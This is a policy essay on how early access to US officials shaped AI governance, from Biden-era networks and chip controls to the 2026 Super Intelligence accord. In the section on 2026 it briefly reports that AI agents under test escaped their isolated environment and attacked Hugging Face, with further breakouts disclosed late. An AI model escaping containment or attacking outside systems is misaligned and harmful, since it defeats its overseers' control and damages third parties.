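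To satisfy the export rules, developers had built deliberately weak settings into their products, and some of those settings remained in use after the government abandoned the policy. Security researchers linked serious flaws to this practice in 2015 and again in 2023. An advocate who wins a bad rule may therefore cause harm that continues after its repeal.

### Vermeer's comparison with AI

In his study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He looked at whether each threatened security or safety, whether it had both military and civilian uses, how hard it was for newcomers to develop, and whether it depended on physical things that governments could control. Encryption and genetic engineering were both risky and fairly easy for newcomers to develop. The main difference was that governments could control laboratories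 and cell cultures much more easily than software.

He thinks that the best model for AI depends on what AI turns out to be like.

- If it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, they could borrow from nuclear policy and might create an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.
- If it poses little danger, they could mostly leave it to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.
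- If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, strict controls of the kind the United States tried on encryption could fail and set economic interests against security. Vermeer would then look to genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies agreed on rules together.

Vermeer does not choose between these, since different AI systems may need different treatment. A single system could also move from the first group to the third. Training it might take a huge data centre, but once somebody publishes or steals its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can copy it for almost nothing. Controls on equipment would work best before that happens.

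His comparison suggests that standing institutions matter more than personal contacts. The agreement on recombinant DNA depended on the national academies, which could bring researchers together. The agreement on encryption collapsed when officials stopped maintaining it. Helping to set up a regular forum between officials and researchers might therefore be worth more to the London adviser than another private briefing.

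Vermeer also expects a moratorium on AI research to fail unless people first agree on the risks. As evidence, he cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which even many signatories ignored. He allows that a serious incident might change this. COVID-19 is a reason for doubt, because it left Americans more divided about virus research. Nobody could establish where the virus came from, so each side could keep its own explanation. People might agree more easily after an AI incident if the developer had to release records that showed what had happened.

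| Case | Who had access before the alarm? | What happened when the alarm came? | What remained ten or more years later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Molecular biologists, through NIH and the National Academy of Sciences | The biologists raised the alarm, wrote the first rules and helped to defeat the bills of 1977–78 | Looser guidelines, the advisory committee and, from 1986, a framework based on existing laws |
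| Virus research | Virologists and their funders at NIH, with some critics on the advisory board | Laboratory accidents led to a pause in 2014; after COVID-19 and a change of government, virologists lost the public argument | A federal funding ban dating from 2025–26, with categories similar to those in a 2004 report |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler, who testified to Gore's subcommittee in 1992 | Scientists seeking federal money distanced themselves from him and his warnings | The federal research programme, without Drexler's machines |
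| Internet | Government-funded engineers, then online companies | Congress restricted indecent material and protected online services in the same law | Section 230 and a habit of letting companies lead; the courts had struck down most of the indecency ban |
| Encryption | The NSA | The NSA tried to restrict research and exports, and companies later fought the controls | Few export controls after 2000, but lingering security flaws |

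## What survived of the access built in Washington before 2025

Recent American AI policy is a more direct test of early access than the older technologies are. Most of the people who gained access before 2025 came from a few organisations with the same main funder, and reporters and senators have examined their records. When the presidency changed parties on 20 January 2025, all the political appointees among them lost their posts.

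### How the network formed

Jason Matheny was central to this access. He had run IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. The following year he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. In March 2021 he joined the Biden White House, with posts in its science office and at the National Security Council, according to CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021).

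The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had released its final report a week earlier. It urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips. Matheny had helped produce the report, and he was in office just when someone was needed to act on it. The cyber commission that Sherman admired worked in much the same way.

Colleagues followed Matheny into government. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology. Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on government records, that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary under a law meant to bring specialists into government, and that the government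 reimbursed the university every month.

Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, or about $32 million a year. This was almost all of the centre's funding. Five of the largest technology companies together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The comparison is rough, because the companies lobbied on everything from taxes to app stores, while CSET's money mostly paid for research. But few others were spending on AI policy at the time, so a single donor could become very prominent.

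The network reached Congress through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements in government offices and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, published when the institute was a year old, found that most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Its co-founder and one of its directors had worked at CSET. The institute started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of the couple's foundations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

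According to Lazzaro's account of an October 2023 Politico report, Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The three senators helping Senate leader Chuck Schumer write AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security, and for two congressional committees that were drafting AI rules.

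### What the critics alleged

People disagree about whether the funder used these fellows to steer policy, though nobody seriously disputes who paid them or where they worked. The critics also disagree with each other about the direction. Politico's sources feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on distant dangers and neglect rules that would restrain technology companies now. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued in 2024 that large AI companies were using such fellows to obtain rules that would hold back their competitors. An adviser in this position can expect backlash from people who want more regulation and from people who want less.

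Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views, and leaves the fellows' work to the offices that host them. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubt the case for chip export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

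No public document shows a donor telling an official what to do, but donors who can choose whom to support don't need to give instructions. A senator's office with no budget for an AI specialist will take a fellow whose salary somebody else pays, and the advice it then gets depends partly on who applied for the fellowship. The Washington Examiner makes the milder point that donors often back people who already agree with them.

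Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which supports chip export controls. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Matheny and Buchanan had joined the government four years earlier.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became president of RAND. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) lists what he spent it on, including a policy training programme, a centre for research on China and a fund for studies that policymakers might need. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) announced a further $2.5 million and praised his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2021 had advised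 people to build credibility first and decide later how to use it, recommended both gifts.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Accounts differ on how much RAND had to do with it.

- Matheny told a staff meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a White House action expected the following week.
- A RAND spokesperson later said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.
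- Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which dealt with safety testing and reporting.
- The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* said in a correction that RAND had drafted the order.

The middle two come from a letter that Cruz sent to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the White House had probably written much of the order by then, and Alstott may have been recommending ideas that were already in the draft. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, and placed Matheny on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though Matheny had left the trust in December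 2023.

RAND clearly had access and very likely had some influence on section 4 of the order. We don't know what the order would have contained without RAND. The main idea was already circulating, since the White House had persuaded the leading companies in July 2023 to promise testing before release. Under the official text (Federal Register, 2023), agencies also had to consider the views of industry, academics, civil society and labour unions when carrying out the order.

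In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that Biden's executive order on AI "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Three months later, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

### The order and the institute after January 2025

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to undo whatever hindered his own policy.

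The reporting duty ended with President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies had been required to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose where they were and how powerful they were. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular, but never finished it. The 10^26 threshold survived in California's 2025 law on frontier models.

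The AI Safety Institute did better. The Commerce Department set it up after the order, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2024 the Daily Beast repeated a report that NIST staff were close to mutiny over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 50 per cent. He got the job anyway. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. A bipartisan bill to give the institute a basis in law passed the Senate Commerce Committee but went no further.

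The institute's first director left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on foreign AI systems and on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Sherman reasonably counts the narrower mission as a loss, but CAISI kept its tests of dangerous capabilities, which matter most to AI safety advocates. The two companies were still working with it in September 2025, when it also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it became more important in 2026.

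Two advisory bodies fared worse. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, lost all its members in January 2025 while it was examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The National AI Advisory Committee still exists in law but is inactive.

### Chip controls

The network's clearest success was in export controls. CSET's researchers had been studying China's dependence on foreign chips and chip-making machines since at least 2020. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a *WIRED* article, reports that Chhabra and Matheny had breakfast in 2022 with Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. They told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Semafor later called Buchanan one of the key architects of the controls.

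On 7 October 2022 the administration announced the resulting rules, which barred American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the announcement a landmark in US-China relations. Earlier administrations had been content to keep China a generation or two behind, as the commission had also recommended, but the new aim was to make the lead as large as possible.

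Early access seems to have changed a major decision in this case, much as Dafoe's asset-decision model would predict. But by 2022 Matheny and his colleagues were officials, with authority that the London adviser will never have. Their main purpose was to stay ahead of a military rival. AI safety advocates disagree about whether that makes a catastrophe less likely, because a government trying to win a race may take more risks.

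The Biden administration tightened its chip export controls in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it went much further and announced the diffusion rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most of the world could buy. GZERO Media's *Biden has one week left* suggested that the new controls might leave a lasting mark of his presidency. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* quotes a journalist who thought that restricting China made sense but that restricting some 120 other countries was much harder to justify. Companies and friendly governments objected. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of it.

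The 2022 export controls stayed in place. The new administration added to them in April 2025 by stopping sales to China of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. By August it had reversed that ban in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. The law on export controls forbids charging fees for licences, so lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that the United States had handed China "the key to unlock their biggest constraint in the AI race". In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for 25 per cent of the revenue. Sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China were still banned at the end of the year.

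| What the network helped to build, or used | Legal form | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip controls | Commerce Department rule | Kept, then weakened | Tightened in April 2025; exceptions for the H20 and MI308 by August and the H200 in December |
| Diffusion rule | Commerce Department rule | Revoked | Announced in January 2025, rescinded in May |
| Biden's order on AI | Executive order | Revoked | Signed in October 2023, revoked on 20 January 2025 |
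| Reporting above 10^26 operations | Part of the same order | Revoked; partly revived | Ended in January 2025; a voluntary request for access to new models followed in June 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute | Departmental decision | Renamed, with a narrower mission | Became CAISI in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary agreements | Kept | Signed in August 2024, still in use in September 2025 |
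| National AI Advisory Committee | Law | Weakened | Dormant by 2026 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Revoked | Lost its members in January 2025 |

The revival in the fourth row is only partial. KNKX's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review new models up to 30 days before release, a month after he had delayed it because he feared losing America's lead. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes a passage that counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public launch. Biden's order required companies to share information about their models. Trump's goes further by asking for the models themselves, but companies may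 decline.

### The investors who arrived in 2025

The people who replaced the earlier network came mostly from venture capital. David Sacks, a San Francisco investor, held a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024 and became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency that December, a post he has since left. Sriram Krishnan joined him from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose two founders had endorsed Trump in July 2024. Michael Kratsios was a technology official in Trump's first term, then worked at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. He returned to run the White House science office, so he, at least, regained his access after four years out of power.

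Sacks went from a fundraiser to a White House post in about six months, while Matheny's group had spent years on research and a commission. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that donors reach senior people sooner, though Sacks was also a well-known podcast host, and Trump evidently liked his views on AI.

Like the technology investors of 2016, the newcomers wanted companies to be free to build and sell AI without asking permission. They thought Biden's officials had exaggerated the danger. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, the same charge Cruz had made. Sacks then faced a similar charge himself, because he had kept some technology investments and needed ethics waivers to do the job.

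They got much of what they wanted in 2025. The administration rescinded the diffusion rule, and Sacks helped negotiate large chip sales to Gulf states. But access to the president did not give them control of Congress, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI.

They were also not the only people Trump listened to on chips. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, met him shortly before the administration reversed its position on the H20. Huang didn't need a network in the White House because he had chips that the U.S. and Chinese governments both wanted.

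These investors provide a second test of early access. They had gained influence with the president by early 2025, when his administration regarded fear of advanced AI as a distraction. Alarm returned about a year later, so the gap between gaining access and the crisis was much shorter for them than for Matheny's group. If their influence faded anyway, a long gap cannot be the only reason early access loses its value.

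### Old ideas in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan. Most of it was about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad, but it also included several ideas from before 2025.

- CAISI would test frontier models for risks to national security, and it would examine Chinese models as well.
- The government would enforce chip controls more strictly and extend them to components of chip-making machines.
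- Researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, a requirement that Biden's order had also sought.
- The government would continue to develop shared computing for academics, the idea for which Stanford had claimed some credit in 2021.
- The government would pay for research into how AI models work and how to control them.

The officials who signed this had no ties to the earlier network, though an AI safety advocate reading it in 2023 would probably have guessed that a friendly government had written it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who did much of the drafting, had opposed several AI safety bills, but he had argued with their supporters for years and took some of their concerns seriously. Proposals can apparently reach a new government through people who disagree with those who wrote them, which fits Kingdon's account of the policy stream.

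Including the ideas in a plan did not guarantee that the government would carry them out. *Trump's AI Action Plan*, a commentary in the newsletter ChinaTalk, welcomed many of them but graded the whole document "would be real nice if it happens". It questioned the administration's sale of H20 chips to China, since the plan itself called denying such chips to adversaries a matter of national security. It also noted that some of the work would fall to the National Security Council and the State Department, which had both recently lost many of the people who might have done it.

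### What decided which policies survived

Legal form explains less about what survived than one might expect. The two chip rules had the same form and rested on the same law, yet one outlasted the change of government and the other was gone in four months. The testing agreements continued despite having no legal force. The advisory committee stopped working despite its statutory basis, because veto points can protect a committee from abolition but cannot make a president use it. These cases are also a poor test of whether legislation lasts, because the network got little of its programme into law.

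Policies with support from both parties survived better. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had both backed chip controls on China and sponsored the bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, while Biden's executive order on AI had become a partisan symbol before the 2024 election. But support in Congress did not stop the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, because the president could allow it without asking Congress.

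The best single explanation is that policies survived if the new administration considered them useful to national security. It kept the controls on China and the tests for cyber and biological risks, and it dropped the reporting duty, which it saw as a burden on industry. The exceptions are the hacking board, which was plainly useful to national security, and the diffusion rule, which Biden's officials had defended on the same grounds. Nobody could confidently separate this explanation from the one about party support, because the table has only eight rows, two of them parts of one order, and policies aimed at China tend to have both party support and national security value.

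The survival of these policies seems to have depended least on the people who built them. The export controls and the testing continued after the appointees were gone. Tarun Chhabra went to work for Anthropic. In a ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he still argued for export controls, now representing a company that controls some of the technology.

The fellows in Congress were better protected, and their access to both parties outlasted the election. Horizon has placed people with nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones, and many received permanent jobs afterwards. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, claims that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then stayed in policy or public service. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, who in 2025 introduced a bill to give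 American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office would not say whether the fellow had helped to write it. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence law, but the final version in December omitted it, after Nvidia had lobbied against it.

A policy's survival is also weak evidence that it would not exist without its early advocates. Trump's first administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the best chip-making machines to China. His second might well have restricted AI chips even if Biden never had. It seems much less likely that Sacks and his colleagues would have founded an institute in 2025 to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. They inherited one that already had staff and agreements with two leading companies, and keeping it required very little of them.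 The early advocates may therefore deserve more credit for the small, since-renamed institute than for the famous chip controls.

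## Who shaped the American response to AI danger in 2026

Two events in 2026 renewed alarm about AI in Washington. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at breaking into computer systems persuaded many doubters that AI could make cyberattacks much worse. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months late. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that independent researchers had discovered some of them first.

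By mid-2026, the Biden administration's AI officials had been out of government for 18 months, while the investors who replaced them were still close to the president. The response to AI danger that year is therefore a test of how much each group's access shaped policy. But the test covers only one year and one president, and Trump makes many decisions personally.

### What the government did

Policy changed in small steps before the July attack. David Sacks, the investor who led the White House's work on AI, left that post. CAISI signed new testing agreements with developers. In June the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models for a few weeks, and Trump signed the order asking companies to let officials review new models before release.

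On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's new preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page document in which the signatories promise "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, checks by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

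Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate AI policy across the government. It first met on 15 October and has 120 days to report, until about 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its subjects include risks to banks, power supplies, water and biosecurity. Its members will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, and what harm excessive regulation might do.

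CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force divided its work among three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is developing ways for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the work on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the work on law enforcement. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents. The Justice Department had set up its own task force a week earlier, mainly to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

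Trump never accepted the warnings about AI danger. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts that he repeatedly called them a "hoax". But under the test drawn from the 2016 White House report, his administration saw at least some AI as dangerous by June, since it would hardly have restricted Anthropic's models if it had thought them harmless.

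### Who was in the room

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes the September meeting as a closed-door session between Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and AI executives. Several of the companies had made similar promises to President Biden in 2023, so their access had survived a change of party. The third view of leverage explains this well, because Trump wanted assurances about how companies test and control their models, and only the companies could give them.

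None of the force's leaders is a company executive. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in the tech industry, according to AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). Clayton had known the president for years, but not because of AI. Sherman observed that members of Congress listen to trusted people close to them before outside experts, and the same seems true of this president. An adviser with ten years' experience explaining AI to officials would have lost the job to someone who had earned Trump's confidence in other ways over the same period.

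The investors gained access when the administration regarded fear of AI as a distraction, and they kept much of it once officials had to respond to actual incidents. Sacks still advises Trump on AI, is an outside participant in the force and will lead its study of risks. Kupor helped build Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Sriram Krishnan left to join the White House in 2025.

Their influence is harder to judge. A voluntary accord suited people who wanted companies to build AI without asking permission, but Trump disliked regulation anyway. Kupor's views also go beyond defending industry. In an October interview reported by MeriTalk, he said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims for itself. He opposed a general slowdown because he expected rival countries to carry on.

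Security officials gained the most authority. Besides Clayton and Michael, the force includes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross share responsibility for carrying out the accord. Baumgartner and Jones described this kind of shift to new institutions. An advocate whose contacts all worked in the White House science office would have needed new ones.

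The force may also prove weak. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority he would have. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Who tests the models

The early advocates' most distinctive achievement in government, the institute that became CAISI, had a difficult year. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

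The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress results that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre would benefit from more money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

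So the institute lasted, but that turned out to be a low standard. Its specialists no longer publish their reports, though they might have more influence than before if the White House reads them. Either way, advocates outside government can no longer cite the results. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more support, so a frontier developer wanted a stronger government tester than the administration was willing to fund.

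Independent evaluators did some of this work in public. On 26 August, METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an otherwise hostile article, calls it the first independent investigation of the incident. A report this detailed would have been difficult to produce without OpenAI's cooperation, so the evaluators' most useful access was probably to a company, which could withdraw it. The accord's outside audits might give such groups a more regular role, although the companies could hire ordinary audit firms instead.

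### Anthropic loses access and tries to rebuild it

Anthropic was in conflict with the government for much of the year. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, after the two disagreed about military uses of its models. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel one. The blacklisting was still a problem in August, when the company named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, as its first head of global affairs (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

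In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the pace of new models. Altman and Musk backed him, but the White House made Amodei its main target. A memo circulated there attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has Moskovitz among its donors. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that the memo described the movement as doom-mongering, globalist and cult-like. Official Defense Department accounts posted slogans that set "Americanism" against effective altruism. On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an organised effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

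Five days later he signed the accord and stood with Trump outside the West Wing. The administration could keep Anthropic out of defence contracts, but an agreement on frontier AI that left out a leading developer would have looked absurd. No AI safety charity could have recovered so quickly. Being indispensable got Anthropic included, but it did not produce an accord that slows anyone down.

Anthropic has also been hiring people whom this administration might trust. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that by October the company had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one to its board, and that OpenAI was recruiting from the same administration. Tarun Chhabra, whom Anthropic hired earlier, had served on Biden's National Security Council, so his closest political contacts were presumably less useful after 2025. If connections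 lose their value in the way Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found, the new recruits' contacts will be most useful until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Anthropic is already preparing for that date. In October it advertised for someone to run a programme for likely presidential candidates in both parties, with work planned for the party conventions and the handover after the 2028 election. The company wrote in the job posting that it wanted every serious candidate to understand the technology and the case for governing it well, according to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026). This is a classic case of early access, with far more money behind it than the London adviser had. The same employee will manage political donations, which led Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator, to ask where informing politicians ends and corporate influence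 begins, as UA.News reports in *Anthropic creates team for U.S. presidential candidates*.

### Access before and during 2026

| Group | Access before 2026 | Part in the 2026 response | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Under both Biden and Trump | Signed the accord; discussing incident reports with the force | Direct access to the president, even for Anthropic |
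| Investors | Strong from 2025 | Sacks leads the risk study; Kupor leads a committee | Still influential in the White House, weaker in Congress |
| National security officials | Through their posts, and in Clayton's case from Trump's first term | Lead the force and oversee the accord | More authority over AI than before |
| CAISI staff | Inside government since the Biden administration | Test models and report informally to the White House | No permanent director and no published results |
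| Independent evaluators | Mostly through developers | METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack | Not among the force's named participants; audits may give them work |
| AI safety advocates | Biden's White House and some congressional offices | Supported bills, an open letter and election campaigns | Under attack from the White House, with new allies in Congress |

Everyone with a prominent role in the autumn's executive decisions already had access to Trump or his administration before 2026. This supports the view that officials in a hurry turn to people they know. But access gained under Biden seems to have carried over only for the companies and, to a lesser extent, CAISI's staff. The table leaves out private phone calls, which may matter a lot with this president.

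### The charge of a coordinated campaign

Trump's allies argued instead that a wealthy network had manufactured the alarm. Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations tied to effective altruism. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Sacks once edited, made the most detailed case.

The newspaper's argument relies on timing and personal connections. On 21 July, by its account, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the attack when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Anthropic was Obernolte's largest listed campaign donor and Lieu's second largest. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits helped organise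 the letter, and the newspaper linked their leaders or funders to effective altruism through past jobs, donations, conference appearances and accounts on an internet forum. METR's report followed in August.

Most of these connections are real, and readers have good reason to want to know about them, but they do not establish that anyone planned the response in secret. The letter's organisers had openly acknowledged the non-profits' support, and an account on a forum is poor evidence of a plot. Obernolte and Trahan had also released a draft bill by 4 June, almost seven weeks before the disclosure. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group in the network complained at the time that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That complaint makes it less likely that the network wrote the bill.

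Kingdon's theory would also predict fast action after a crisis when people have proposals ready. Sherman had publicly urged AI safety advocates to prepare in this way, and an advocate would call the result preparation rather than premeditation, the newspaper's term. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that a few donors fund many of the organisations that officials and journalists hear from, since a politician might mistake these for independent voices.

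Members of the effective altruism movement mostly reply that critics misunderstand how it works. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misinterpret them in good faith (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He saw the attention as a chance to explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can said the movement has no leader, which can mean that nobody tells its story. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the same conference in New York, credited the movement's AI safety pioneers with getting anyone to take the issue seriously.

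Having no leader is only a partial answer, because organisations with the same funder can pursue the same goals without instructions. Brandes's claim is also more generous than the evidence supports, since the escaped agents would have frightened people anyway. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics who answered the administration more directly called its attack a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

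The campaign is nonetheless a clear case of the backlash Leicht had warned about. Advocates' ties to one donor and one movement let opponents apply one label to all of them, including people who had never met Amodei. Meanwhile, the administration took up outside audits and incident reporting, both already in the FRONTIER Act, so the advocates' ideas fared better than the advocates themselves, as had happened with the AI Action Plan of 2025.

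### The midterm elections

Outsiders can use elections to help choose the officials they will later have to persuade. In 2026, two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its funders include AI safety advocates and Anthropic, a frontier developer that has made large donations.

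The biggest contest between the two super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First, was the June primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier models, came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A separate analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of the two networks' spending in primaries.

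The industry gained little from Bores's defeat, since the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat mobilised AI safety advocates, and after OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, three times what the network had spent on the race. Bores said the network's spending had helped to raise the issue.

Leading the Future then became more cautious, putting about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its riskiest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

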